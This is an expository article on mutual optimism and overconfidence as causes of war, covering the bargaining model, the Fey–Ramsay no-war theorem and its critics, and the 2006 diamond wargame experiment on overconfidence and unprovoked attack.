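# Overconfidence and Mutual Optimism as Causes of Fighting: Wargame Experiments and Language-Model Agents

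## What it means for both sides to expect to win

Mutual optimism is one proposed cause of war. Two opponents are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, even though only one of them can win. A side that expects to win demands a lot in negotiations, and if both sides do this, there may be no settlement that satisfies them, even if neither wants to fight for its own sake. Political scientists and historians have debated the idea for half a century, mostly as it applies to states, but the same reasoning applies to strikes, lawsuits and other disputes that two parties can settle by agreement or by an expensive contest. Experimenters have studied people who play rival leaders in wargames, and researchers now put language models in similar roles.

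### Why fighting needs explaining

War is wasteful because both sides, including the winner, would have done better to agree to the final settlement beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this waste the central puzzle of the subject. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops two states that know war will be destructive from finding a bargain to avoid it. An essay published thirty years later by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) raises much the same questions. If one side will clearly win, why does the other not give in at the start? If the two are heading for a standoff, why not negotiate before the slaughter?

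Wanting the same thing explains why two sides quarrel but not why they fight, since they could divide it according to their strength, with the stronger side taking more. Even if war looks profitable to one or both of them, that isn't enough to explain fighting, because a deal might look more profitable.

### When no deal exists

In a simple model of the puzzle, two sides, A and B, dispute something, such as a province, that is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. They can divide it peacefully or fight, in which case the winner takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whichever side wins, in the same units as the prize. Each side also has a win estimate, pA or pB, which is the probability it gives to its own victory if they fight.

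For A, then, fighting is worth

pA × 1 + (1 − pA) × 0 − cA = pA − cA.

A should turn down any share smaller than this, and B should turn down anything smaller than pB − cB. If A's share is x, B gets 1 − x, so both sides prefer peace only when

pA − cA < x < 1 − pB + cB.

The divisions that satisfy this make up the bargaining range. Its width is 1 + cA + cB − (pA + pB). When the two sides agree about the odds, their estimates add up to exactly 1 and the range is as wide as the total cost of the war, because the cost they avoid is the surplus they have to share. Optimism eats into that surplus. Once

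pA + pB > 1 + cA + cB,

nothing remains of it, and no division suits both.

Suppose two sides are contesting a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If both put their chances of winning at 0.5, each will accept 0.4, so there is room for a deal. If both put their chances at 0.65, each demands 0.55, and the two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize. Here are those two cases and two others, all at the same cost.

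| A's win estimate | B's win estimate | Sum | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | none |

When both sides put their chance of winning at 0.55, they are mutually optimistic but can still settle. Mutual optimism shrinks the bargaining range, but it rules out a deal only when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the total cost of fighting. If side A puts its chance of winning at 0.90 and side B puts its own at 0.35, B expects to lose. But A gives B only a 0.10 chance, and that disagreement is enough to prevent a deal. So "both sides think they will probably win" is too narrow a description of the problem, as Fey and Ramsay (2016) point out in a footnote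 to *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*.

Mutual optimism can be much more common than situations where no deal is possible. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, each side knows its own strength but not its opponent's, every level of strength is equally likely, and war again costs each side 0.1. The weakest possible side puts its chance of winning at 0.375 and the strongest at 0.625. In half of random pairings, the two sides' estimates add up to more than 1. Their sum exceeds 1.2, the point above which no division would suit both sides, in only 2% of pairings.

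The more war costs relative to the stakes, the more optimistic both sides can be and still reach a settlement. In Fearon's illustration, two players bargain over $100 and can fight for it at a cost of $20 each. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each holds out for $80 and they fight. But fighting is so expensive in this example that both players could believe they had a 69 percent chance of winning and still find a split to agree on. When the cost of war is small relative to the prize, a much smaller error is enough to prevent agreement.

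The model assumes that the prize can be divided, but two claimants to one throne cannot easily take half each. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana. Rivals can also use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. The model also assumes that leaders do not enjoy risk. A leader who does, like a compulsive gambler, might refuse a fair split for a chance at everything. Leaders who dislike risk widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

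### Disagreement about strength

The best-known statement of the optimism account, *The Causes of War* by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, was first published in 1973, before the model was developed. Blainey surveyed the international wars fought since 1700 and concluded that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." A Kirkus review that year quoted the phrase "a dispute about measurements" as the book's premise. On this view, peace comes when the two sides agree on who is stronger, and fighting is the most reliable way to find out. According to a Hoover Institution review of the book, Blainey also predicted that war is very likely if two nations are at odds over something vital and both expect to win easily, and unlikely if neither is confident or if both foresee a long struggle.

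The start of the First World War is the standard example of both sides expecting to win. Debs (2020) recalls in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that when Russia ordered general mobilization in July 1914, which was sure to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated.

Fearon's 1995 article gave disagreement about strength a smaller role in explaining war. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might fight. They may have private information that they have an incentive to hide or exaggerate, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon also argued that war does not require disagreement about relative power, since two states can agree on the odds of winning while one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

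Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), accept Blainey's insight but call optimism only a starting point. Optimism shows why two sides might refuse each other's terms, but something else must turn that refusal into fighting. For example, one side may make a stingy offer in the hope that its opponent is weak, then find out that the opponent is strong.

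### Different information or bad judgment

Two sides can arrive at conflicting estimates of their chances of winning because they know different things or because they judge badly. A government knows the state of its own army, its war plans and what its allies have promised in private, while its opponent has to guess. Bad judgment can arise when leaders come to believe their own propaganda about their soldiers' courage, or when analysts with the same facts reach different answers because war is complicated. Fearon counts only the difference in information as a source of disagreement between fully rational opponents. His view rests on the common prior, the assumption that actors would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Blainey put most of the blame on moods and the evasion of reality, though many readers took him for a rationalist.

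If the two sides disagree only because they know different things, they could in principle share what they know, agree on one estimate and settle, but sharing will not help much if one of them is deluded. This distinction also matters for the theory, because Fey and Ramsay proved in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that under certain conditions, rational opponents who differ only in their information will not fight out of mutual optimism.

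Real cases tend to mix the two. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5. Fearon attributes much of the gap to Japan's better information. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. But many Russians also held the Japanese military in contempt. That may have been prejudice, or a reasonable guess about an army that kept its improvements secret. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, thought the secrecy might account for it.

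Hindsight makes overconfidence harder to identify. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, Geoffrey Lehmann calls Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick win in Ukraine in 2022 a classic example of unjustified optimism. Yet Debs (2024) notes in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that most Western analysts expected the same thing, and by one widely used index Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. The forecast was wrong, but it counts as overconfidence only if it was unreasonable on the evidence available in February 2022.

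### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence means a win estimate, or other self-assessment, that is higher than the facts warrant. Psychologists have used the word for at least three things, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did. A student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz but believes she got five has overestimated. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against other people, as a student does if she thinks she got the top score when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

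Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy suggest that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. After a very hard quiz, you guess that you did somewhat better than you really did, and that the others did better still. In one experiment they cite, participants on average gave themselves a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. If two such people competed, their win estimates would add up to 0.12, far below the total of more than 1 that mutual optimism requires.

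Overplacement is the most relevant form of overconfidence for the study of fighting, because a win estimate compares two sides. A general who overrates both armies by the same amount may still get the odds right, but one who is realistic about his own troops and underrates the enemy's will get them wrong. The psychological evidence therefore calls for care, since by Moore and Healy's count only about 5 percent of empirical studies of overconfidence looked at overplacement, while 64 percent looked at overestimation. Overprecision plausibly matters too, because a leader who is too sure of an estimate has little reason to revise it when the enemy turns out to be willing to fight.

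Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance is well calibrated at that level if seventy of them happen. In a classic experiment, people answered two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they were right. Their confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. Testing calibration takes many judgments. One lost war cannot show that an estimate of 65 percent was too high, since a side with a true 65 percent chance of winning loses about one war in three.

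Two sides can both be well calibrated and still be mutually optimistic. In Fey and Ramsay's example, the strongest possible side estimates its chance of winning at 0.625, which is exactly how often it would beat opponents drawn at random. When two such sides meet, their estimates add up to 1.25, too high for a deal both would accept, even though neither has misused the information it had.

### Aggression, and why an attack does not reveal its cause

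The discussion so far has assumed that neither side likes fighting. Fearon sets aside the possibility that states do, noting that war is wasteful unless they enjoy it "as a consumption good". Aggression here means a taste for fighting that remains even when an actor knows the odds and costs. It is a preference, unlike overconfidence, which is a belief. The economist Chris Blattman makes a similar distinction. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists "intangible incentives", such as a desire for revenge, separately from uncertainty and misperception. Blainey thought little of the idea that people have an inborn love of fighting. According to Lehmann, Blainey's book gives it no more weight than an inborn love of peace.

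Aggression can be added to the model as a term gA, the satisfaction A gets from the fight itself. War is then worth pA − cA + gA to A. If the costs stay at 0.1 and B correctly estimates its chances at 0.5, B will give up at most 0.6 of the prize. An overconfident A that puts its chances at 0.8 and has no taste for fighting will hold out for 0.7. So will an A that knows the odds are even but values the fight itself at 0.3. Both refuse B's best offer. If both then attack, an observer who sees only the attack cannot tell which A it was, because pA and gA affect the decision only through their sum.

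An attack can also have other motives. A leader whose soldiers and citizens bear the costs will act as though cA were close to zero, and a frightened leader may attack only because they expect the other side to attack first. The result of the war is also weak evidence of overconfidence, since attackers can win or lose whether or not they were overconfident.

Leaders' statements are not reliable evidence of how likely they think they are to win. A state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its confidence, and its opponents know this. In July 1914, German officials dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for this reason, but the Russians meant them. Experimenters have an advantage over historians because they can tell players their true odds before they choose whether to attack, then count how many still do.

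## Whether rational opponents can fight because both are optimistic

An opponent who is ready to fight probably has some reason to expect a good result. A side that thought itself stronger should therefore become less confident, and its opponent should reason the same way. Fey and Ramsay based their 2007 theorem on this reasoning, and political scientists have since argued about whether the theorem's conditions hold in real crises.

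### Betting on the higher die

Fey and Ramsay introduce the idea with a game between Alice and Bob. Each rolls a die and sees only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to bet on having the higher roll. If both say yes, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either says no, there is no bet.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Three of Bob's possible numbers are lower and only two are higher, so the bet looks worth taking. By the same reasoning, both players should bet with a 4, 5 or 6 and decline with anything less. But the bet goes ahead only if both agree, and Bob will decline if he has a 3 or less. So if Alice bets with a 4 and Bob accepts, she can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Now nobody bets with less than a 5, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and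 should decline too. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would pay the fee for a certain tie, so they never bet.

Governments' confidential reports on their troops and allies correspond to Alice and Bob's dice. Two governments with very favorable reports might each expect to gain from a war, but only if neither considers why the other is willing to fight.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers any crisis that meets these conditions:

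- The two sides have a common prior and draw correct conclusions from what they know.
- War is costly for both sides, and both know it. A settlement wastes nothing, or at least less than war does.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either side can have the settlement instead, even after the other has decided to fight.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, such as which side is stronger, but not on which side backed down.
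- War is self-evident on its eve: both sides know that it is coming, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

In such a crisis there is no equilibrium in which war occurs. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own.)

The proof is short. Suppose there were such an equilibrium, and collect all the situations in which the two sides, A and B, go to war. Call this collection W. In each of these situations A must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, or it would have chosen the settlement. The same must therefore hold on average across W. If pA, cA and rA now stand for the averages across W of A's chance of winning, its cost of war and its share in the settlement, then

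pA − cA ≥ rA, and likewise pB − cB ≥ rB.

Now add the two together. Only one side can win, so pA and pB add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement. That leaves

1 − (cA + cB) ≥ 1,

which is impossible if war costs anything.

In any single situation, each side's private information may make it optimistic. But when war is self-evident, both sides know they are somewhere in W. Because they share a prior, they would agree on the average odds there, and those odds cannot favor both of them.

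The argument comes from economics. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. Economists then derived "no-trade" theorems, which show that it cannot be common knowledge between two people that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset, because one person's eagerness to sell is a reason for the other not to buy. Fey and Ramsay extended this to a case where the alternative to fighting, a peace settlement, is also uncertain.

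Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, call their setting a thought experiment. They chose its conditions to rule out every cause of war except mutual optimism, rather than for realism, so that they could see whether war would still occur. The settlement therefore cannot depend on who backs down. If a side could win the whole prize by standing firm against an opponent who negotiates, both sides might stand firm and fight even when they agreed exactly on the odds, so optimism would not be the cause.

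### When one side can start a war alone

Slantchev and Tarar based their reply on the fact that a government, unlike someone offered a bet, cannot be sure of avoiding a war by refusing to fight.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so that war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but under the theorem's conditions A can choose the settlement and B must accept it. Since nothing in this example is uncertain, peace results from the rule that lets one side impose it on an opponent who prefers war, not from anything the two sides have learned about each other. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a sensible model of a crisis must give each side at least as much from peace as it expects from fighting. Their objection is strong, because the theorem's rule fits a duel, which both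 sides must agree to, better than an invasion, which one side can start alone.

A gambler with a strong hand hides it so that the other player will bet, but a government with a strong army would like to show it, since the opponent may then give way without a war. A weak government wants to look strong for the same reason. An opponent that appears ready to fight may therefore be strong or bluffing, so each side learns much less than Alice and Bob do. To convince its opponent, a strong government has to do something that a weak one would be afraid to do, which usually means taking a real risk of war. Two optimistic governments can therefore end up fighting because each tried to correct the other's optimism.

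### Gambling on a low offer

Rational opponents can also fight because of what bargaining theorists call the risk-return trade-off. A side that offers less gets a better deal if the opponent accepts, but the opponent is more likely to refuse and fight. Slantchev and Tarar consider this trade-off and risky attempts to prove one's strength the two most prominent ways optimism can lead to war.

A makes B one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B may be weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is weak with probability q. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the prize.

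A weak B will accept 0.2 or more, because that is what war is worth to it (0.3 − 0.1), and a strong B will accept 0.6 or more. A therefore has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, B accepts for certain and A keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B refuses, and A has to fight a war that is worth only 0.2 to it (0.3 − 0.1). On average, the low offer is worth

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

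to A, which is better than 0.4 whenever q is more than 1/3. A understands the risk perfectly well. It gambles because the generous offer would give away too much if B turned out to be weak.

A estimates its chance of winning as 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. Here are the outcomes for several values of q.

| Chance that B is weak (q) | A's win estimate | Sum with strong B's estimate of 0.7 | Is there a deal that A and a strong B both prefer to war? | A's offer | Chance of war |
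|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.08 | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.16 | yes | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.32 | no | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.38 | no | 0.2 | 0.05 |

When q is 0.8, the outcome largely fits Blainey's account. A and a strong B both expect to win, no division satisfies both, and they fight. When q is 0.4, A expects to lose, and both A and a strong B would prefer peace to war if B's share were anywhere from 0.60 to 0.64. But A still makes the low offer, because the gamble is worth 0.44 to it and the safe offer only 0.40. If B is strong, they fight even though both would have preferred one of those deals.

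The last column fits poorly with the optimism account. Once A is confident enough to gamble on the low offer, war becomes less likely as A grows more confident, as Fey and Ramsay pointed out in their 2016 paper. This is because a rational A is confident only when B is probably weak, and a weak B accepts the low offer.

Overconfidence can cause wars that accurate beliefs would prevent. Suppose B is weak only 20 percent of the time, but A believes the figure is 80 percent. A realistic A would make the safe offer, and there would be no war. The overconfident A makes the low offer, which leads to war 80 percent of the time. Accurate confidence, by contrast, makes war less likely in this example once A is already making the low offer.

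### Would a phone call prevent the war?

One objection to the example is that the war starts only because A's offer was final. When B refuses 0.2, A learns that B is strong and lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.3, so A is no longer optimistic when the war starts. A would now gladly offer 0.6 and B would accept, but the rules don't allow another offer. Fey and Ramsay make this point with a "hot line". If two countries both know that they are about to fight and can still telephone each other, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

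Slantchev and Tarar answer that A can remain optimistic enough to risk war after B refuses an offer. Let B be weak, middling or strong, with a chance of winning of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and let A think these equally likely. The costs are still 0.1. A's best opening offer is one that only a weak B would accept. If B refuses, A knows that B is middling or strong. If A could then make one final offer, it would risk war again, because an offer that only a middling B would accept is worth 0.375 to A, while an offer that even a strong B would accept is worth 0.35.

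Slantchev and Tarar also worked out what would happen if the side happy with the status quo could reopen talks whenever its opponent chose war. That side then keeps making offers that concede nothing, the opponent can never fight, and the status quo lasts forever. They call this result "obviously substantively silly". Without a point at which talks end, the threat of war has no force.

Both arguments have merit, since the war in the example depends on a deadline and real crises often have deadlines. Whether a side gambles also depends on who can make offers. When one side has all the bargaining power, as A does here, it gambles whenever the odds favor doing so. Earlier work by Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu found that if both sides can make offers, other equilibria exist, and in some of them nobody gambles. Private information about strength can therefore lead rational opponents to war, but it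 does not have to.

### Optimism without war, and war without optimism

Slantchev and Tarar also made a stronger claim, that in their model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. They got this result by defining A as optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make the low offer. Fey and Ramsay replied that this makes the claim true by definition, and the example above supports them, because the claim fails under other definitions. If mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of winning add up to more than one, then A and a strong B are mutually optimistic when q is 0.2, yet they settle. If it means that no deal suits both sides, then they are not mutually optimistic when q is 0.4, yet they may fight.

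Fey and Ramsay also object that B cannot be called optimistic in such a model, because B knows the true odds. In their own examples, both sides have private information. The clearest is in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019), where two countries each hold half of a prize and either can start a war. Each country has poison gas, gas masks or neither, with equal probability, and knows only what it has. A country with gas beats one with neither 90 percent of the time but loses to one with masks 70 percent of the time. In any other war, each side is equally likely to win. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

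Averaged over the three possible opponents, a country with either masks or gas has a 0.57 chance of winning, and a country with neither has a 0.37 chance. If two countries with masks face each other, each values war at about 0.52, which is more than the half it already holds. Their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.13, too much for any deal to suit both. But they do not fight. Masks help a country only against gas, and an opponent with gas will attack whatever the country does. Its own decision therefore matters only when the opponent is not attacking, which means the opponent has no gas and the odds are even. The country learns this from its opponent's failure to attack, much as a player in the dice game learns from the opponent's willingness to bet.

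In the same game, a country with gas attacks one with neither. The victim expects to lose, and the two countries' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to only 0.93, so this war occurs without mutual optimism. The game also includes a case in which the countries are mutually optimistic but do not fight.

In the second example in Fey and Ramsay, war can break out even though no country had reason to want it. Two-thirds of countries are sound, and one-third are vulnerable, meaning they have a weakness that gives a sound opponent a 65 percent chance of winning. In all other wars the two sides have even chances, and war costs each side 0.1. A sound country has a 55 percent chance of beating an opponent drawn at random, so war is worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it has in peace. If everyone expects peace, nobody attacks. But if a sound country expects other sound countries to attack,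 it will be at war with them whatever it does. Its own choice then matters only if its opponent is vulnerable, in which case attacking is worth 0.55, more than peace. If all sound countries reason this way, war breaks out in eight pairings out of nine.

Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in games where either side can start one. If wars occur at all in such a game, some must occur without it. They also find that war depends on whether one side could be optimistic. In their 2011 paper, they compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may well be on when both are in, but either student can switch it on alone.

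Allowing the sides to bargain does not restore the link between mutual optimism and war. Fey and Ramsay (2016) modeled one side making an offer while both have private information about their strength. They tried several definitions of mutual optimism, and none made it both necessary and sufficient for war. In these models, a side that is a little stronger than it might have been demands more to show its strength. Slightly weaker sides then have a reason to copy it, and some demands become too high for the opponent to accept. This happens even when the side making the demands is almost certain to lose a war, because the incentive comes from being stronger than the opponent might suppose, not from expecting to win.

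If two leaders' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 1.3 before a war, that does not prove that optimism made them fight. Uncertainty about strength could still have caused the war even if the estimates added up to only 0.95. Fey and Ramsay do not deny that such uncertainty can cause wars, but they dispute that it does so by making both sides optimistic.

### Opponents who start from different beliefs

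All of these models assume a common prior, and the 2007 theorem can fail without one. Suppose A and B have the same facts, but each thinks those facts give it a 0.7 chance of winning. Each knows the other's estimate and thinks it is wrong. A learns nothing when B prepares to fight, because A already knew B's estimate. The two averages in the proof now come from different priors and can add up to 1.4. If war costs each side 0.1, no deal will satisfy both.

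Alastair Smith and Allan Stam published a model of this kind in 2004. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam 2006) describes it as one in which two nations bargain while disagreeing about which would win a war fought to a decisive end. The model belongs to a line of work going back to the economist Donald Wittman, who argued in 1979 that wars continue until the two sides' expectations converge.

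In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) accept that models with different priors are mathematically consistent, but they reject Smith and Stam's reasons for giving up the common prior. Their main objection, set out in 2007, is that different priors leave the disagreement itself unexplained. They also proved that any model with different priors has an equivalent in which the sides share a prior but process information badly, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of taste. An experimenter might still care about the choice, since someone who misreads evidence may need a different remedy from someone who reads it correctly but began with a different view.

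Muhamet Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) shows that bargainers with different priors can still agree. In its model, two people take turns to divide something, and each is too optimistic about how often they will get to make the offers. A little of this optimism can delay a deal, because each side wants to wait for its turn. But if both will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree at once. Each knows that the other will still demand a lot tomorrow, so whoever makes tomorrow's offer will gain little from it, and neither has much reason to wait. However, Yildiz's bargainers cannot fight, and their optimism is about who will make offers, so the result does not apply to two sides who both expect to win a war and can start one today.

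### July 1914

In the theorem, an opponent's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength. Debs thinks real governments find this evidence much harder to read. In a study of the July Crisis, Debs concludes that mutual optimism is still a rationalist explanation for war, given how hard it is to work out an enemy's motives.

Fey and Ramsay quote Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who expected a conflict with Russia within a year or two and believed Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it could still come out fairly well. They use the quotation against the optimism account because it suggests that Germany fought out of fear of a growing Russia. But the quotation can also support Debs. If Germany might have been ready to fight because its position was getting worse, Russia could infer little from that readiness about who would win in 1914. Russian leaders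 could have noticed it, thought about it carefully and remained optimistic.

Mutual optimism can lead rational governments to fight only if they are uncertain about two things. They must be unsure of the odds of winning, because otherwise their estimates would not conflict. Fey and Ramsay note that if the only secret is how much war would cost each side, some deal is always better for both than fighting. Governments must also be unsure of each other's motives, because otherwise they would learn from each other and their estimates would converge. Governments plausibly had both kinds of uncertainty in July 1914. Moltke's words fit either account of the war, so they don't show which is right.

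### Opponents who do not learn from each other

Real leaders reason less well than the players in these models. Fey and Ramsay partly allowed for this by extending their theorem to players who ignore bad news. They later gave the example of a ruler who would recognize an imminent victory but never a certain defeat. Under the 2007 conditions, even two such rulers do not fight. A ruler who misses the bad news judges by the average odds across a wider range of cases, and these averages still cannot favor both sides.

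The theorem fails for rulers who are deluded, meaning they rule out the true state of affairs. A ruler who is sure of winning a war they are bound to lose will fight it. The theorem also fails with some milder errors, where the conclusions a ruler draws in one situation are inconsistent with those they would draw in another.

The theorem also assumes that players consider what the opponent's choice to fight implies, and people may well not do this. In the dice game, players who don't will bet on every 4, 5 and 6. When Alice rolls a 4, she expects to gain 1/6 before the fee, but she loses an average of 2/3 in the bets that Bob accepts. Before the fee, each player expects to gain an average of 1/2 over all the bets that go ahead, but actually breaks even.

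Alice's estimates are accurate over all the numbers Bob might have rolled, and too high only in the bets that take place. Fey and Ramsay compare this kind of problem to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction tends to be one who overvalued the prize. An experimenter who tested Alice on randomly chosen opponents would find her well calibrated, even though she is overconfident every time she bets on a 4.

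Slantchev and Tarar describe a more stubborn case, in which a leader believes that his side is superior and that his opponent is too blind to see it. Nothing she does will change his mind, and he may be willing to fight just to teach her a lesson. If she thinks the same of him, their threats will not bring their estimates any closer. Some language models even become more confident after an opponent argues its case.

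## The 2006 wargame experiment on overconfidence and attack

In theory, a leader who overestimates their chances of winning can start a war that a leader with an accurate estimate would avoid. In *Overconfidence in wargames*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) looked for this effect in people by having them play rival leaders in a simulated crisis. In a follow-up study, *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) still cited the experiment as an exception to an almost complete lack of experimental data on overconfidence in political settings.

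### The diamond game

The team recruited 200 people and obtained complete data from 186. Each player led an imaginary country and faced one anonymous opponent over a computer network. Both countries claimed an area with newly discovered diamonds. A game lasted up to six rounds, and either leader could go to war. Everyone received $20 for playing, and winners received another $10.

Before the game, each player predicted where they would finish among the 200 players, with 1 as the best rank. They ranked themselves again after playing. The main outcome was unprovoked attack, meaning an attack launched before the other side had used any violence. Retaliation is a poor test of the theory because a player already under attack may fight back whatever the odds.

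The team also measured testosterone and narcissism, because the idea behind the study came partly from evolutionary biology. On that view, overconfidence helped our ancestors in fights by raising their morale and helping them bluff opponents, and people still have the tendency today, when wars involve mass armies and distant commanders.

### Confident men and frequent wars

The 200 players predicted an average rank of 72.3 for themselves, better than the 100.5 that correct predictions would have averaged. Men predicted 56.5 on average and women 93.9, so almost all of the overconfidence came from the men. Players who ranked themselves highly did not go on to do better.

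War broke out in 47.8 percent of games. The 47 players who launched unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves higher than the 137 who did not. This difference was just within the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049, where the threshold is 0.05). If confidence and attack were unrelated, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. The difference was not significant among men (p = 0.075) or women (p = 0.64) when each group was analyzed separately.

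Testosterone was related to how well players expected to do, but not among men or women separately. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish its influence from that of other differences between the sexes.

### Is a high self-ranking overconfidence?

The economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) showed in *Overconfidence?* that a group whose average member claims to be well above average doesn't necessarily contain people who are wrong about themselves.

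In their example, a third of drivers are highly skilled and never cause accidents. Another third, of medium skill, have a 2/5 chance of causing one in a given period, and the unskilled third have a 4/5 chance. At first nobody knows which group they are in. After one period, 3/5 of drivers have not caused an accident, and each of these can correctly work out that they have a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. So 60 percent of drivers can rate themselves above average without making a mistake.

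The same thing can happen with ranks from 1 to 200. Suppose each driver names the middle rank of the group they most probably belong to. Those without an accident will say about 34, and those with one will say about 167. The average answer is then about 87, which is better than the middle rank of 100.5, even though everyone has reasoned perfectly. If drivers instead report the average of all the ranks they might hold, weighted by probability, they will say about 71 and 145, and the average answer will be exactly 100.5. The wargame players could have reduced their beliefs to a single rank in either way. In a later version of the argument, *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) concluded that data showing people rank themselves better than average can never by themselves demonstrate overconfidence.

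The wargame offers better evidence than the average prediction, however, because the team could compare predictions with results. Rational players who predict a rank of 30 need not finish 30th, but on average they should finish ahead of those who predict 120, and in this experiment they did not. This may be because results over six rounds against a single opponent depend heavily on luck and on who the opponent is. Players who understood that should have predicted ranks near the middle. The men did not, so many of them were probably overconfident.

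Other experiments make this conclusion more plausible. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) designed tests that meet the objection about drivers, and still found that people placed themselves too high on easy quizzes. Moore and Healy found that hard tasks have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let people vote on whether a vocabulary test or a die roll would decide who got a bonus. Most voted for the die when the test was difficult and the money was real. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online and found that nearly three-quarters preferred the test. Some of Protte's participants said they liked having control over the outcome, which is a reason to choose the test even without expecting to do well. The wargame result may therefore depend on how easy the game looked to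 people before they played it.

### A rank is not a win estimate

The self-rankings measure overplacement, but the theory of mutual optimism concerns win estimates. A rank can be roughly converted into a win estimate. A player certain of finishing at rank 56.5, the men's average, would expect to outperform about 72 percent of the other players. For the women's average, the figure is 53 percent. But these are chances of doing better than a random opponent in the game as a whole. A player might expect to do well because they think they are good at negotiating, without being particularly confident in their army. Someone who expects to finish 150th may still see a good chance of winning a war against a neighbor who has neglected their defenses. The player learns about that neighbor only during the game, after making the prediction.

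In a 2012 article, Johnson and colleagues described the earlier result as overconfidence "about the probability of success". They illustrated overconfidence with a tennis player who expects to win 75 percent of matches and loses them all. Judging the wargame's attackers in the same way would require knowing how likely each attacker thought they were to win the war they were about to start and how likely they actually were to win it, and players' predicted ranks don't provide either number.

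### Men were more confident and attacked more

A player's sex predicted both their confidence and whether they attacked. Attackers could therefore be more confident on average than other players even if confidence had no effect on anyone's decision.

The averages for men, women and the whole group imply that about 58 percent of the players were men. Men could therefore have made up 75 percent of the attackers and 52 percent of everyone else. If attackers were exactly as confident as other players of the same sex, their average self-ranking would then be about 66, and everyone else's about 74. The gap of eight or nine places would come entirely from the larger share of men among the attackers.

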